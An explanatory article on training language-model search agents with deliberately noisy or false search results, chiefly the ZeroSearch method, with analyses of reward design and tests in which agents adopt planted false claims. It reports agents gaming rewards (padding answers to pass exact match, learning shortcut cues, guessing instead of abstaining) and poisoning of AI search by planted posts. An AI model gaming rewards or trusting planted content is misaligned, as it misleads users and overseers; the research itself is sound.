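# Training search agents on deliberately bad search results

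## Why would anyone train a search agent on bad search results?

A search agent is a language model that answers questions using a search engine. It writes its own queries, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with standard retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system typically retrieves documents once and the model answers from whatever it was given.

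Researchers now train many search agents by trial and error. The model searches, answers, and earns a reward if the answer is right. Some researchers deliberately make the search results worse during this training, either by having another language model write unhelpful or false pages or by planting many copies of a false claim among the documents. They hope this practice will help the agent cope with an unreliable web. It is still unclear whether the agent learns to judge sources or only learns what one generator's bad pages look like.

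### How a search agent works and how it learns

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that several later projects reuse. The model writes out its reasoning, and if it lacks a fact, it writes a query between two special markers. The software pauses the model, runs the query, and pastes the top results into the text the model is working from. The model then reasons about the results and either searches again or writes a final answer. If it does neither, the software inserts a line prompting it to rethink. The software ends the run if the model reaches a limit on the number of actions.

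In an invented example, a search agent is asked what year the lighthouse at Kessing Point was first lit. It searches for the lighthouse and finds a page explaining that the Marrowick harbor board built it. It then searches for the board's records, finds an annual report that dates the first lighting to 1887, and answers "1887". The report is the primary evidence, meaning the passage that settles the question.

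In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a question, receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Jin and colleagues use an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. In its simplest form, the score is 1 if the answer exactly matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The agent earns no credit for a clever query, for choosing the harbor board over a travel blog, or for confirming the date.

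In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, the agent makes several attempts at the same question. Attempts that score above the group's average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. Training also updates the agent only on the words it wrote, not on the text it retrieved. Since nothing in this process labels documents as good or bad, the agent can learn about sources only from the score at the end of each attempt.

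### Where the search results come from during training

The most realistic option is a live search engine. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent this way in *DeepResearcher*, but it took a lot of engineering. Training could send about 4,096 requests at once, so they spread the work over 50 servers. Search providers limited the request rate, and some websites blocked the crawler or served it irrelevant content. The team also stored results for about a week to avoid paying twice for the same query. In *SearchGym*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) calculated that 30,000 questions, with eight attempts each and three searches per attempt, require 720,000 paid calls and cost more than $500 for a single pass through the data. That is a small expense for a large company but a larger burden for a university group that needs dozens of runs. Researchers also can't control what the agent reads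 when it uses a live engine.

A fixed corpus solves the cost problem. The usual choice is a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages that a local program can search for free. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) compared a local Wikipedia corpus with live Google results, holding the other settings constant. Local training ran 13.1 times faster, and the resulting agent was only 1.88% less accurate on average over five tests. However, the corpus and the answer keys do not always agree. Zhang and colleagues point to outdated facts and ambiguous questions, which can deny an agent its reward for correct reasoning or give it one for a lucky fabrication. Zheng and colleagues call such settings "highly sanitized" because they rest on the assumption that the collection always contains the needed information.

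In a simulator, a second language model acts as the search engine and writes documents in reply to the agent's queries. This avoids search fees and lets researchers control the quality of the results. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) switch between useful and useless documents by changing a few words in the simulator's instructions. The drawback is that one model writes all the search results. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) warn that environments built by language models can contain hallucinations and are limited by the generator's ability.

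Researchers can also produce bad results on demand without a simulator. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) keeps the fixed Wikipedia corpus and adds false passages written by another language model.

### Four ways for a search result to be bad

"Bad" covers several different faults, and a careful reader would handle them differently. Suppose the agent has just searched for the Kessing Point lighthouse.

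The first search result gives the opening hours of the lighthouse café. Everything on the page may be true, but Sun and colleagues call a document like this noisy because it does not contain enough information to answer the query. A careful reader drops the page and writes a better query, but has no reason to trust the café's website less.

Now suppose the agent finds a well-written local history page that dates the first lighting to 1878. This is a misleading document, one that looks relevant but states a false answer. Nothing on the page shows that the date is wrong, so a careful reader can catch the error only by checking another source, ideally the harbor board's own report. That takes at least one more search on a question that already seems to have an answer.

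You can recognize a low-credibility document by its address, style or structure. A site with a long hyphenated address, an advertisement after every paragraph and the headline "11 lighthouse secrets they never told you" might still give the correct year, 1887. These warning signs concern the source and don't show whether this particular date is right, so a careful reader treats it as a lead and checks it against a better source.

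The last case is an echo, a paraphrased copy of a bare claim that adds no independent support. The agent finds eight pages that all give 1878 in slightly different words, and all eight go back to one mistaken post. A hurried reader counts them as eight independent sources, while a careful one checks where the date came from, finds that none of the pages cites anything, and keeps looking for a record. Echoes also take up the top of the results and push the harbor board's report out of sight. Even when the claim is true, the copies make readers more confident without adding evidence.

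Practice with one of these faults may not help with another. For example, learning to search again after an unhelpful page gives an agent no practice at doubting a page that looks helpful.

### How often real searches return bad pages

The case for this training depends partly on how common bad pages are in real search results. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for content farms, sites that publish thin, keyword-stuffed articles to climb the search rankings. They had the language model GPT-4.1 write a query that each of 1,000 fictional users might plausibly type, and collected up to ten Google results per query. GPT-4.1 then judged the 8,933 pages and flagged 380 of them, or 4.3%, as probable content farms.

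Across 1,000 queries, that is about one such page for every two or three searches. The figure is rough because the same model wrote the queries and made the judgments. It also counts only pages that look bad, not respectable pages that are wrong.

Dong and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without Google. Its answer changed on 46. These changes weren't necessarily mistakes, but when the researchers read through them, they found that the model had usually become more willing to accept risky treatments, often after reading sources such as anecdotal blogs. They also cite a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page, exposed a private key, and lost about $2,500.

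Other measurements suggest that the web is mixed in quality rather than mostly bad. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1, with Reuters at 1.0 and Facebook at about 0.41. First-page Google results averaged 0.611, though only about half of them had a score. The pages cited in Google's AI-written summaries averaged 0.732, so some selection already happens before a reader sees an AI answer. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, ran a detector on the sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited and judged about 16% of them to be AI-generated. They point out that AI-generated text is not always poor.

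Planting a false page is also easy. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published posts about a concept they had made up, and most of the AI search services they tested cited the posts within a week. This was an easy case, because the concept existed nowhere else and the services had no true page to cite instead.

### Why a reward earned on clean text never pays for checking

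Ordinary training probably doesn't teach search agents to check the pages they find, which makes bad pages on the web a bigger problem.

Suppose the first answer an agent finds is true with probability *a*, and one more search to confirm it would raise that probability to *b*. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, the extra search raises the expected reward by *b* − *a*. In a corpus without false pages, *a* is already close to 1, so the extra search adds almost nothing. If false pages make the first answer true only 80% of the time, and checking raises this to 90%, the extra search adds 0.1 to the expected reward per question, so training can reinforce it.

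The group comparison in GRPO leads to the same conclusion. On clean text, an attempt that stops at the first page with a date scores 1, and so does one that goes on to find the harbor board's report. Both scores equal the group's average, so training favors neither. If anything, the careful attempt is at a disadvantage, since it uses more of the limited number of searches and has more chances to go wrong.

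Yang and colleagues found behavior that fits this account. The released Search-R1 agent made 2.49 searches per question on the ordinary corpus. When they added eight repetitions of an answer, it made about 1.9, and the drop was almost the same whether the repeated answer was true or false. The agent seems to stop searching once a page states an answer. Untrained models also rarely kept searching after seeing the repeated answer, so training on clean text may not create this habit, but it doesn't discourage it.

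Training discourages abstention, or declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient, more directly. Exact-match scoring gives 0 to both a wrong answer and "I cannot tell", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Yang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with the Search-R1 recipe and tested it on questions whose supporting evidence they had deleted. The model abstained on 47% of them before training, but within 100 training steps the rate had fallen to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run.

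Zheng and colleagues also rewarded only the final answer, yet they report that their agent came to cross-check. In one run it found the correct answer with its first search and kept going to verify it. This is compatible with the argument about clean text, because they trained on the live web, where pages disagree and checking can help the agent answer correctly. The finding also comes from reading selected transcripts, so it shows that the agent sometimes checks, but not how often or whether the live web was the cause.

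Training on deliberately bad documents is an attempt to expose an agent to unreliable pages without using the live web. An old copy of Wikipedia also contains errors, but the answer key for questions based on it may be out of date too, so the reward may penalize a correct answer. When researchers plant the false page, they know the right answer, so the reward stays accurate while the search results become harder to judge.

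### Judgment, suspicion or pattern recognition

An agent could respond to this training in several ways that look alike in its behavior. Source skepticism is a readiness to check or discount a source when there is reason to. The useful kind is discernment, which means trusting good sources and doubting bad ones, but an agent could instead learn blanket distrust and doubt all sources more. A discerning agent rejects the history page that gives 1878 and accepts the harbor board's report, while an agent with blanket distrust rejects both. A test made up only of bad pages would give the two agents the same perfect score.

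The main worry with a simulator is that the agent will learn a shortcut cue, a surface feature that happens to distinguish false pages from true ones. For example, if the simulator's false pages tend to be slightly shorter or rely on a few stock phrases, the agent could earn its reward by noticing the length or phrasing without weighing any claims. The cue would be useless on the real web, where other people and other models write the bad pages.

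Agents trained with reinforcement learning do find shortcuts of this sort. Kabra and colleagues trained agents to search template-written articles about imaginary people in rule-generated fictional worlds. When questions narrowed the target down by its attributes, the agents learned to find the right article with a single verbatim query that exploited a rare attribute. This let them skip breaking the question into steps, the skill the questions were supposed to teach.

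In the same experiments, agents trained only on these artificial articles scored about 1.7 times as high as before on three question sets drawn from the real Wikipedia. Learning to search in a made-up world can therefore improve an agent's searching in the real one. But the made-up worlds contained no planted false articles, so the agents got no practice at doubting them.

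## How does ZeroSearch make its search results worse during training?

Before training the agent, Sun and colleagues teach ZeroSearch's simulator, which stands in for Google, to write both useful and noisy results. They raise the share of noisy results as the agent trains, then test it on the real Google, which it has never used. They later revised the paper, changing how they label documents, one of the main experiments and many of the scores.

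### Teaching a model to write search results

Any large language model can imitate a page of search results, but Sun and colleagues found that the style differs noticeably from a real search engine's. They therefore started by collecting real examples. They had a language model answer questions by searching with a live engine over several turns, and they saved each query with the documents the engine returned.

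Next, Sun and colleagues used a language model to judge separately whether each document held enough information to answer the query. Documents that passed became examples of useful results, and the rest became examples of noisy ones. The model doesn't check whether a document is true, so a page that wrongly dates the Kessing Point lighthouse to 1878 could pass.

The first version of the paper used a cruder rule, which counted everything retrieved during an attempt as useful if the final answer was right and as noisy if it was wrong. The lighthouse café's opening hours would count as useful whenever the model went on to find the correct year. The harbor board's report would count as noisy if the model found it and then misread the date.

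The team then fine-tuned the simulator, continuing its training on the labeled pairs. They did this with the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions (3B, 7B and 14B) of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. After that, the simulator stays unchanged while the agent trains.

### One word in the prompt

The simulator is prompted to act as the Google search engine and return five documents of about 30 words each. The fixed prompt also contains the agent's query, the question the agent is trying to answer, and the correct answer. Either "useful" or "noisy" appears in a few places in the prompt to set the quality of the documents.

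Thirty words is about the length of the preview under a Google link, so the agent works only from previews and never opens a page. The previews in the simulated results that Sun and colleagues print also lack web addresses, so the agent can judge a source by little except its wording.

The simulator's prompt includes the correct answer because a small model lacks the knowledge to write good results about every obscure topic. Unlike a real search engine, which can fail to find the answer, the simulator always has access to it and writes results that either include the answer or leave it out.

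One printed example is about the birth date of the director of the Icelandic film *Reykjavík-Rotterdam*. In useful mode, the 14B simulator wrote five documents. Two are nearly identical and give the right date, 30 June 1963. Two contain the false claim that the film won the Golden Bear, the top prize at the Berlin film festival, and one is about a documentary on a nuclear power plant. So "useful" means that the answer is somewhere among the five documents, which can still include invented or irrelevant material. In noisy mode, the date is missing.

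A single quality word covers all five documents, so one random draw sets the requested quality of the whole page of results. ZeroSearch never requests, say, three good documents and two bad ones, though the simulator sometimes produces a mix by accident, as the film example shows.

### What the agent gets rewarded for

The agent uses the same loop as Search-R1, and its reward also depends only on the final answer, but that reward is more forgiving than an exact match. Sun and colleagues use the F1 score, which measures how many words the agent's answer shares with the answer key:

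reward = 2 × IN / (PN + RN)

IN is the number of words the agent's answer shares with the answer key, PN is the number of words in the agent's answer, and RN is the number of words in the key. If the key is "Cambridge Blue", the answer "Cambridge Blue" scores 1 and "blue" scores 0.67. A 20-word answer that includes both words scores 0.18.

That last case is the reason for the choice. In early experiments with exact match as the reward, Sun and colleagues saw the agent write very long answers to improve its chances of including the right one. (A strict exact match would give such an answer nothing, so their check was presumably looser than the name suggests.)

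The F1 score can give partial credit for a wrong date. If the correct answer is "30 June 1963" and the agent answers "30 June 1964", two of the three words match, so the agent earns 0.67, while "I cannot tell" earns 0. Guessing therefore beats abstaining by even more than it does under exact match.

As in Search-R1, training updates the agent only on the text it writes, a rule called document-token masking. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a 3B Llama model (Meta's open model family) averaged 35.26 on the final tests with masking and 30.14 without it. Masking keeps the agent from imitating the simulator's style, but the agent can still learn to react to that style because it reads every document before deciding what to do.

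### The noise schedule

At each training step, a formula sets the probability that the simulator will write noisy documents:

p_i = p_s + ((b^(i/m) − 1) / (b − 1)) × (p_e − p_s)

Here p_i is the probability at step i, and m is the total number of steps, so i/m is the fraction of training completed. The probability starts at p_s and ends at p_e. The base b, 4 by default, controls how sharply the curve bends.

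Suppose a schedule starts at 0 and ends at 0.75. Halfway through training, i/m is 0.5, and 4 to the power 0.5 is 2. The fraction in the formula is then (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or one third, and one third of 0.75 is 0.25. The same calculation gives about 0.10 a quarter of the way through training and 0.46 three quarters of the way through.

The curve rises slowly at first and faster later. With b = 4, its average is p_s plus about 0.39 of the distance from p_s to p_e. For this schedule, which goes from 0 to 0.75, the average is 0.29, compared with 0.375 for a straight line. About half of all the noisy pages come in the last quarter of training.

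| Point in training | From 0 to 0.75 | From 0 to 0.25 | From 0.25 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One quarter | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Three quarters | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| End | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Sun and colleagues chose the start and end values separately for each model family. The schedule for the 3B Qwen model averaged about 0.10, matching a rise from 0 to 0.25, while the one for the 3B Llama model averaged about 0.35, matching a rise from 0.25 to 0.5. In a run with 64,000 searches, Qwen would get roughly 6,000 noisy pages and Llama 22,000. Two agents trained with ZeroSearch can therefore have had very different amounts of practice with bad results.

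The team gives two reasons for starting with good results and then making them worse. If the results are poor at the beginning, the agent may never work out what the task is. The agent also has no incentive to improve if the results stay good until the end. Records of one Llama run fit the first reason. Early in training, the number of turns per question dropped sharply as the agent stopped making pointless searches. The number then rose together with the reward, and both leveled off. The reward held steady even though the share of noisy pages was still growing, so the agent must have been getting better at coping with them, whether by searching again or by answering from what it already knew.

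The schedule depends only on how far training has run, so an agent that is struggling gets the same noise as one that finds the task easy. Later methods try to fix this weakness with adaptive schedules.

### Does the agent cope with the real Google?

Sun and colleagues trained the agents on two standard question sets: Natural Questions, which contains questions people typed into Google, and HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article. They then tested the agents on these two sets and five others, giving them five live Google results per search. The score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the answer key, averaged over the seven sets.

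In the revised paper, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B (not yet trained to follow instructions) averaged 40.93 after ZeroSearch and 39.51 after Search-R1. Search-R1 here means the same general recipe trained with real Google search results instead of the original project's Wikipedia corpus.

The gap of 1.4 points is small, and it looks smaller after a comparison with the first version, where the same two averages were 38.61 and 38.00. The Search-R1 agent doesn't use the simulator, so a better simulator can't explain why its score rose by 1.5 points between versions. Something else in the training or testing changed, and it raised the baseline by more than the gap between the two methods.

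In the first version of the paper, ZeroSearch had a higher average score than Search-R1 in five of six comparisons, although Sun and colleagues wrote that it consistently beat every other method. It trailed slightly in the sixth, with the instruction-trained Llama model (31.19 against 31.35). One of the five wins also depends on a suspicious score. The instruction-trained Qwen 3B agent scored 66.19 on Natural Questions, while the other search agents trained with reinforcement learning, including the larger ones, scored between about 40 and 44. On the other six question sets, it averaged 27.5, compared with 30.9 for its Search-R1 counterpart.

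An agent trained only on invented search results could use real ones about as well as an agent trained on Google. In the first version, a 7B Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning to reason without searching averaged 24.95, while the same model trained with ZeroSearch averaged 38.61.

### How much the simulator matters

Sun and colleagues also varied the simulator while keeping the agent the same, a base Qwen2.5-3B model. They tried three sizes, each with and without fine-tuning on real search results. These are the average scores on Google from the first version:

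| Source of results during training | Prompt only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 3B simulator | 28.71 | 32.44 |
| 7B simulator | 29.74 | 33.06 |
| 14B simulator | 31.12 | 33.97 |
| Real Google | 32.47 | |

Fine-tuning the simulator helped by about three to four points at every size. A fine-tuned 3B simulator even produced a better agent than a 14B simulator that was only prompted.

The team attributes this to the remaining difference in style between the prompted simulators and the real engine. If that is right, the agents picked up habits that depended on how their training documents were written, and those habits worked less well on documents written differently. The prompted simulators may instead have written less informative results, and the scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

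Training with the fine-tuned 14B simulator also scored 1.5 points higher than training with Google. But the simulator had the correct answer in its prompt, and the team could control the quality of the documents it wrote. Neither was true of Google, so this result doesn't show that invented documents are better training material than real ones.

### What other groups found

Other groups have since used ZeroSearch's simulators. *CuSearch* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used the released 7B simulator to train a Qwen2.5-3B model. With ordinary GRPO, the model averaged 44.5 on the same seven question sets, about ten points more than Sun and colleagues' 3B agents scored on Google. Shen and colleagues' training setup differed in other ways, and they ran their main tests inside the simulator, where a model built to work with the correct answer in its prompt writes each page of results. Scores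 from those tests don't show how well an agent would do on the web.

The same caution applies to the improved version of the method. Updating the agent mainly on the attempts with the most searches raised the average from 44.5 to 56.3 in the simulator, but part of that gain could come from extracting more answers that the simulator already has.

Another method, SSRL, drops the separate simulator and has the agent practice on search results it writes itself. According to *More-Efficient Agentic Search*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way answered 30.2% of questions correctly with its own invented results and 46.8% with Google. Three of the four models tested did better with Google. So an agent can learn to use a search engine without practicing on one, which supports Sun and colleagues' main result. The comparison doesn't show whether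 practice with Google would have worked even better.

Zhang and colleagues think that simulating a search engine with a language model is often not enough to train agents for long tasks that need many steps of reasoning. The seven question sets don't test this, since their questions all have short factual answers.

Evidence also suggests that how search results are degraded affects what the agent learns. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compares an agent trained with simulated search with one trained on a live engine. The simulated previews deliberately left out details, so the agent had to open the full page to get them. Both agents cut their searches from about five per task to 3.5. The simulator-trained agent increased the pages it opened per task from 2.5 to 4, while the live-engine agent dropped to 1.5 because real previews often contained enough detail. On WideSearch, a benchmark for search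 agents, the simulator-trained agent reached an F1 score of 50.3% for individual items, compared with 45.6% for the live-engine agent.

The flaw in those previews had an obvious remedy, which the agent learned. ZeroSearch's noise is less specific. When the answer is missing from all five previews and there are no full pages to open, the agent can do little except search again or guess.

### What it costs

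Sun and colleagues estimate that a training run of about 12 hours makes 64,000 searches. These would cost $586.70 through SerpApi, a service that sells access to Google results. Renting graphics processors to run the simulator for the same period would cost $17.70 for the 3B version, $35.40 for the 7B and $70.80 for the 14B.

The estimated number of searches looks low. Each run has 200 steps, with 64 questions per step and five attempts per question, or 64,000 attempts in total. The estimate therefore allows for one search per attempt, although these agents often make several. If they average two, the Google bill doubles. The simulator would also have more to write, but its processors are partly idle while the agent's parameters update, so it has some spare capacity. Because of this idle time, Sun and colleagues suggest sharing one simulator among several training runs.

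The price per search matters even more than the number of searches. SerpApi charges about $9 per thousand searches. Zhang and colleagues' estimate for their own setup implies a price that could be as low as $0.70 per thousand. At that price, 64,000 searches would cost about $45, less than the 14B simulator. ZeroSearch therefore saves a lot of money compared with an expensive search service and may save nothing compared with a cheap one, though control over the quality of the results is an advantage in either case.

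### Does the schedule itself help?

Sun and colleagues credit part of ZeroSearch's success to the gradual increase in noise. They tested this in a different way in each version of the paper.

The first version of the ZeroSearch paper tested a reversed schedule, which started training with the most noise and ended with the least. The base Qwen 3B model averaged 33.97 with the normal order and 32.89 with the reversed one. The gap was much wider for the instruction-trained model, 33.02 against 28.12, but most of it comes from the normal order's suspicious score of 66.19 on Natural Questions. On the other six sets the gap is about 1.4 points.

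Reversing the order may also have changed the amount of noise. If the team swapped the start and end values in the formula, the reversed curve would stay high for most of the run and drop only near the end. A schedule from 0.25 to 0 would then average 0.15, compared with 0.10 for one from 0 to 0.25.

The revised paper replaced this test with a comparison against constant noise, in which the simulator wrote noisy documents with a probability of 0.5 throughout training. The gradual schedule scored higher again, with 34.47 against 32.59 for the 3B Qwen model and 36.07 against 34.84 for the 3B Llama model.

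The difference in the amount of noise is much larger here. If the team used its usual settings for the gradual arms, Qwen's schedule averaged about 0.10, so its constant arm had five times as much noise. Llama's schedule averaged about 0.35, so its constant arm had less than one and a half times as much. The gradual schedule might have won because the noise built up slowly, or just because it contained fewer bad pages. The difference in score was also bigger for Qwen (1.9 points against 1.2), as you would expect if the amount were responsible, but two models are too few to settle it. A constant arm at 0.10 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama would have kept the amount the same and tested only the order.

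The effects of the schedule are also small, given that the experiments report only one score per arm. In the first version, switching from GRPO to PPO, another common reinforcement learning algorithm, changed the average by 0.2 points for Qwen and 1.2 for Llama. The choice of schedule changes scores about as much as the choice of algorithm does, and the differences may be no larger than random variation between runs.

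Neither test includes a noise-free run, in which the simulator writes only useful documents throughout training. The Google-trained agent can't serve as that comparison, because its search results varied in quality and came from a different source. The scores that Sun and colleagues report are compatible with noisy documents having improved the agent, made no difference, or lowered its accuracy by an amount that the simulator's other advantages made up for.

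## Does ZeroSearch's noise teach an agent to doubt a source?

ZeroSearch's noise probably doesn't teach an agent to doubt a source. Its noisy documents mostly leave the answer out and seldom contain a wrong one, so an agent can do well in training without ever rejecting a claim. Yang and colleagues later tested a released ZeroSearch agent on a corpus with planted false claims, and it adopted them more often than any of the six other trained agents in the comparison. However, the comparison didn't include a ZeroSearch agent trained without noise, so it can't show what effect the noise had.

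### What the noisy documents contain

Sun and colleagues print two more queries with both a useful and a noisy reply from the 14B simulator. The first is about who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, and the answer is Tom Dumoulin. The noisy reply mentions the prize money for second place, a time gap of 1 minute 47 seconds, a Swiss rider's victories and the awards at the end of each stage. The closest thing to a competing answer is a fragment that puts Joop Zoetemelk second, but next to the year 1978.

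The other query is for the sequel to Caleb Carr's novel *The Alienist*. The correct answer is *The Angel of Darkness*. The five documents in the noisy reply describe the first novel, explain what an alienist was and advertise the television series. All are more or less on topic, but none names a sequel, right or wrong.

The useful replies contain falsehoods too. One document in the useful Tour de France reply correctly puts Dumoulin second but puts Geraint Thomas third, although Thomas won the race. Believing this wouldn't affect the agent's answer, because the question is only about second place. On their project page, Sun and colleagues say the simulator learns the contrast between "relevant and irrelevant documents", which fits these examples better than a contrast between true and false.

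The simulator learned this style from real Google previews, which are public in the *SimulationTuning dataset* on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. Of the first 20 examples, 14 are labeled "noisy", and most of these are scraps of text. One reply to a question about an actress includes an alphabetical list of words starting with "actor".

About a third of the 14 are near misses, true statements that answer a slightly different question. For a question about when Serena Williams won her last Grand Slam title, the answer key has 2017, but the noisy previews describe wins in 1999 and 2015. For another, about when season 4, episode 18 of *Empire* aired, the previews give the date for season 6, episode 18.

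Near misses can make agents less accurate. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote benchmark questions so that the answers changed, then added true documents supporting the new answers to the collections that agents searched. Across 12 model-benchmark pairs, accuracy on the original questions fell by 5.9 points on average and by 17.3 in the worst case. So ZeroSearch's noise may give an agent some useful practice at checking that a fact fits the question. But the previews about *Empire* are right about their own episode, so an agent can learn to reject them by reading closely, without any reason to distrust whoever published them.

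Training on some of the labels would teach an agent the wrong lesson. One question asks when "the new honda civic" came out, and the answer key gives mid-2017. The previews labeled noisy discuss the 2025 and 2026 models, which is what anyone asking at the time of the search would have wanted. If the simulator writes similar replies during training, an agent earns no reward for believing the newer information. Two of the 14 replies labeled noisy also contain the right answer.

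### What the reward pays for

After a noisy reply, the agent usually has no answer to accept or reject. It can search again or answer from memory, and the reward strongly favors searching again.

For the 7B Qwen models, the probability of a noisy reply rises to 0.75 by the end of training. If each search gets its own random draw, the chance that three searches in a row all return noisy documents is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.42. The chance of at least one useful reply is therefore 0.58, compared with 0.25 for an agent that gives up after one search. The smaller models finish training with less noise, so they have less need to persist:

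| Searches | All noisy, 7B Qwen (0.75) | All noisy, 3B Llama (0.5) | All noisy, 3B Qwen (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.004 |

Suppose the agent answers correctly 80% of the time after a useful reply and 27% of the time from memory. The 80% is invented, but the 27% is the average score, in the revised ZeroSearch paper, of a 7B Qwen model trained to reason without searching. At the end of training, an agent that searches once and then answers would be right about 40% of the time, and one that searches up to three times would be right about 58% of the time. The reward doesn't penalize extra searches, so the agent has good reason to keep searching.

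When a document does contain an answer that fits the question, that answer is very likely to be right, because the simulator has the correct answer in its prompt and leaves it out of most noisy replies. Looking for a second source would then add almost nothing to the expected reward, as in a clean Wikipedia corpus.

An agent could therefore earn nearly the maximum reward by accepting any answer that fits the question, searching again if there isn't one, and guessing when the searches run out. It would handle the lighthouse café's opening hours well, but it would also believe the history page that dates the first lighting to 1878.

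Choosing between good and bad documents side by side could teach the agent more, but in ZeroSearch a single random draw sets the requested quality of all five documents in a reply. The agent has to pick the relevant fragment out of a useful reply, which often contains off-topic ones too, but it almost never has to weigh a true answer from a good source against a false one from a bad source.

When the documents disagree, it happens by accident, and the agent has little evidence for deciding which is right. One useful example in the tuning data asks when the Brooklyn Dodgers moved to Los Angeles. Four of the five previews point to 1957, which matches the answer key, and one has 1958. The previews have no web addresses, so the easiest way to get the reward is to go with the majority, which is a bad habit when search results repeat one another.

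ZeroSearch could make an agent more gullible than training on clean text would. The agent sees many replies without an answer and many with a correct one, so it may learn to treat any reply that contains an answer as a good one. But the noisy replies also force the agent to answer from memory some of the time, and that practice might help it hold on to what it knows when a document contradicts it. Neither effect is easy to predict from the reward alone.

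### Searching again is still useful

Real searches often fail the first time, so an agent needs to keep searching after a useless page. Sun and colleagues include a transcript in which a ZeroSearch agent is asked where the father of Clara Novello, a nineteenth-century singer, was born. The first search returns fragments about Goethe's daughter-in-law and the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. One fragment mentions Vincent Novello and his eldest daughter. The agent concludes that he must be the father, searches for his birthplace, and correctly answers "London, England".

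The agent used a clue in a poor set of results to write a better query, instead of just repeating the first one. The second set of results included a preview about a different man, who was named after Vincent Novello and born in Genoa, and the agent ignored it. But three of the other four previews named London, so an agent that picked the most common answer would have reached the same one. The transcript is good evidence that the agent persists, but weak evidence that it judges its sources.

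### What happened when the claims were false

Yang and colleagues tested this kind of judgment more directly. They planted copies of a false claim in a Wikipedia corpus that still contained the primary evidence. They then took the questions each agent had answered correctly on the clean corpus and measured how often it switched to the planted claim, a rate they call conditional deference. Agents generally resist irrelevant documents better than false ones, so this is a harder test than adding irrelevant documents.

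ZeroSearch had the highest rate of the seven released agents at every number of copies. The last column gives evidence reach, the share of runs in which the agent retrieved the primary evidence:

| Agent | One copy | Three copies | Eight copies | Evidence reach with eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroSearch | 53.0% | 69.6% | 72.9% | 7.3% |
| Search-R1 | 46.0% | 63.3% | 69.1% | 13.3% |
| Range of the other five trained agents | 33.3–48.4% | 54.2–64.5% | 58.6–72.2% | 13.0–21.0% |
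| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9% | 57.2% | 58.8% | 7.1% |

One copy of a false claim overturned more than half of ZeroSearch's correct answers. The gap between ZeroSearch and the untrained model was 11 points with one copy and 14 with eight. ZeroSearch found the evidence about as often as the untrained model did, while each of the other trained agents found it at least 1.8 times as often.

The rule the reward encourages would produce this pattern. A planted claim looks like the answer, so the agent never gets a search that turns up no answer, which is what ZeroSearch taught it to respond to. Eight copies of the claim are also more than enough to fill the three results of a first search.

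But part of it may have a simpler explanation, which is that ZeroSearch was also a weak searcher in this setting. On the seven ordinary question sets, using the same Wikipedia corpus, it averaged 35.1% exact match, the lowest of the seven agents (Search-R1 averaged 38.4%). It also scored lowest, at 11.2%, on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several articles and which supplied some of the questions for the false-claim test. An agent that struggles to find evidence has less to check a false claim against, however skeptical it is.

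Yang and colleagues also repeated the test with a rule that hides passages the agent has already seen, so that each new search returns different ones. ZeroSearch did slightly worse, adopting the false claim on 55.4%, 70.4% and 74.7% of questions, and its evidence reach stayed at 7.4%. The rule can help only if the agent keeps searching, and agents trained on the final answer seldom search again once a page gives them an answer.

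More persistence helps up to a point. When Yang and colleagues forced Search-R1 to search at least three times, with the same rule in place, its evidence reach with eight copies rose from 14.0% to 29.5%. Its conditional deference fell from 40.3% to 20.2% with one copy, but only from 64.4% to 55.5% with eight. So even if ZeroSearch's persistence carried over to pages that offer an answer, it would probably not be enough against a claim that appears many times.

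### What else could explain the result

The comparison with the untrained model is a little unfair to ZeroSearch. Yang and colleagues gave the untrained model a prompt that let it abstain, but ran ZeroSearch with its own prompt, which has no such option. A model that abstains can't adopt the false claim, so the option might have lowered the untrained model's rate of adopting it. They checked this for Search-R1, whose rate was slightly higher with the option than without it (66.0% against 64.4% with eight copies). The prompt is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 14 points, although they didn't run the same check on ZeroSearch.

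The samples are also small. The untrained model answered only about 200 of the 1,114 questions correctly on the clean corpus, so chance alone could move its rate by about seven points in either direction. Yang and colleagues don't report how many ZeroSearch answered correctly. The gap between ZeroSearch and the untrained model with eight copies is probably real, but the 0.7-point gap between ZeroSearch and the next most easily misled trained agent is too small to tell them apart.

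Part of the poor result could also come from an unfamiliar test format. Sun and colleagues' main agents trained on five Google-style previews of about 30 words each, while the test returned three Wikipedia passages of about 100 words each.

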